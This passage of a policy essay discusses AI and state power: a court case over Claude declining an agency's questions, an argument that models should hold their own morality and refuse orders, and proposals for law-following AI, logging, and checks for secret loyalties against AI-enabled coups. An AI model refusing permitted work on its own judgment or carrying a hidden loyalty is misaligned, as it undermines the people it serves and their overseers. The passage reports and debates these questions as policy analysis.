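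A model can also refuse requests on its own because its developer trained it to. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and the appeals court accepted this as evidence of a risk. The government had argued that a refusal during a military operation could lead to deaths. The court ruled that the government did not have to show that Anthropic intended any harm. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that agencies could now use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions hinder their work.

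Dwarkesh would like models to have a robust morality of their own. His example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who judged a warning of American missiles to be false and broke protocol by not reporting it. A model is a less dependable safeguard than an officer like Petrov, because the government can test it in advance. In Leipzig, the leadership would have risked a mutiny by testing whether the militia would shoot. Officials can put an order to a model ten thousand times in private, and if it refuses, they can buy another or retrain an open-weight one. Every copy of the model they choose will behave in much the same way, so there may be no exception at the border crossing.

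### Rules for governments that use AI

Forethought wants legislatures to set the limits instead of leaving them to suppliers, and it regards this as feasible in the United States because Congress has to pass defence and intelligence bills every year. Its proposals for government use include:

- **Limits on force.** No one person could command enough military AI for a coup. Some uses of autonomous weapons would need several people's authorisation, and technical restrictions could keep the weapons from operating in certain places. At present a Pentagon directive governs these weapons, and the department can rescind it at any time.
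- **Limits on surveillance.** Congress would restrict the purchase of personal data from brokers.
- **Law-following AI.** Developers would train government models to obey the law as well as their instructions, and in particular not to help overthrow the constitutional order.
- **Records and inspection.** Agencies would log all their use of AI as federal records. Software would flag suspicious behaviour to a court or a congressional committee, GAO would have more capacity to audit, and whistleblowers in national security could go to Congress.
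- **Several suppliers.** The armed forces would buy from more than one company, and developers would have outsiders check their models for secret loyalties.

Logging could restore some of the oversight lost to automation. A policeman rarely writes down every order he receives, but an AI agent can record each instruction and each step it takes. Inspectors could use their own AI to search millions of these records. This works only if someone independent can read the logs, which is least likely in classified work, where Forethought expects oversight to be hardest.

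Buying from several suppliers makes it harder for one company to control the army through a hidden loyalty, but it also makes any one company's refusal easier to ignore. The proposals don't resolve this tradeoff. Michael also wants several models, but his stated reason is that a single one might fall behind the frontier.

Law-following AI is difficult to define, as Forethought admits. Developers would have to decide which laws count and how certain a model must be that an order is illegal before it refuses. The rule would also do little about the cheaper systems in the table. A program that averages incomes or matches number plates cannot judge whether an order is legal, so only limits on its use and records that somebody checks can restrain the officials who run it.

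Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections on his way to seizing power. A president can rescind a directive with a signature, but he needs Congress to repeal a statute, and the attempt would warn people of what he intended while he still needed some of them.
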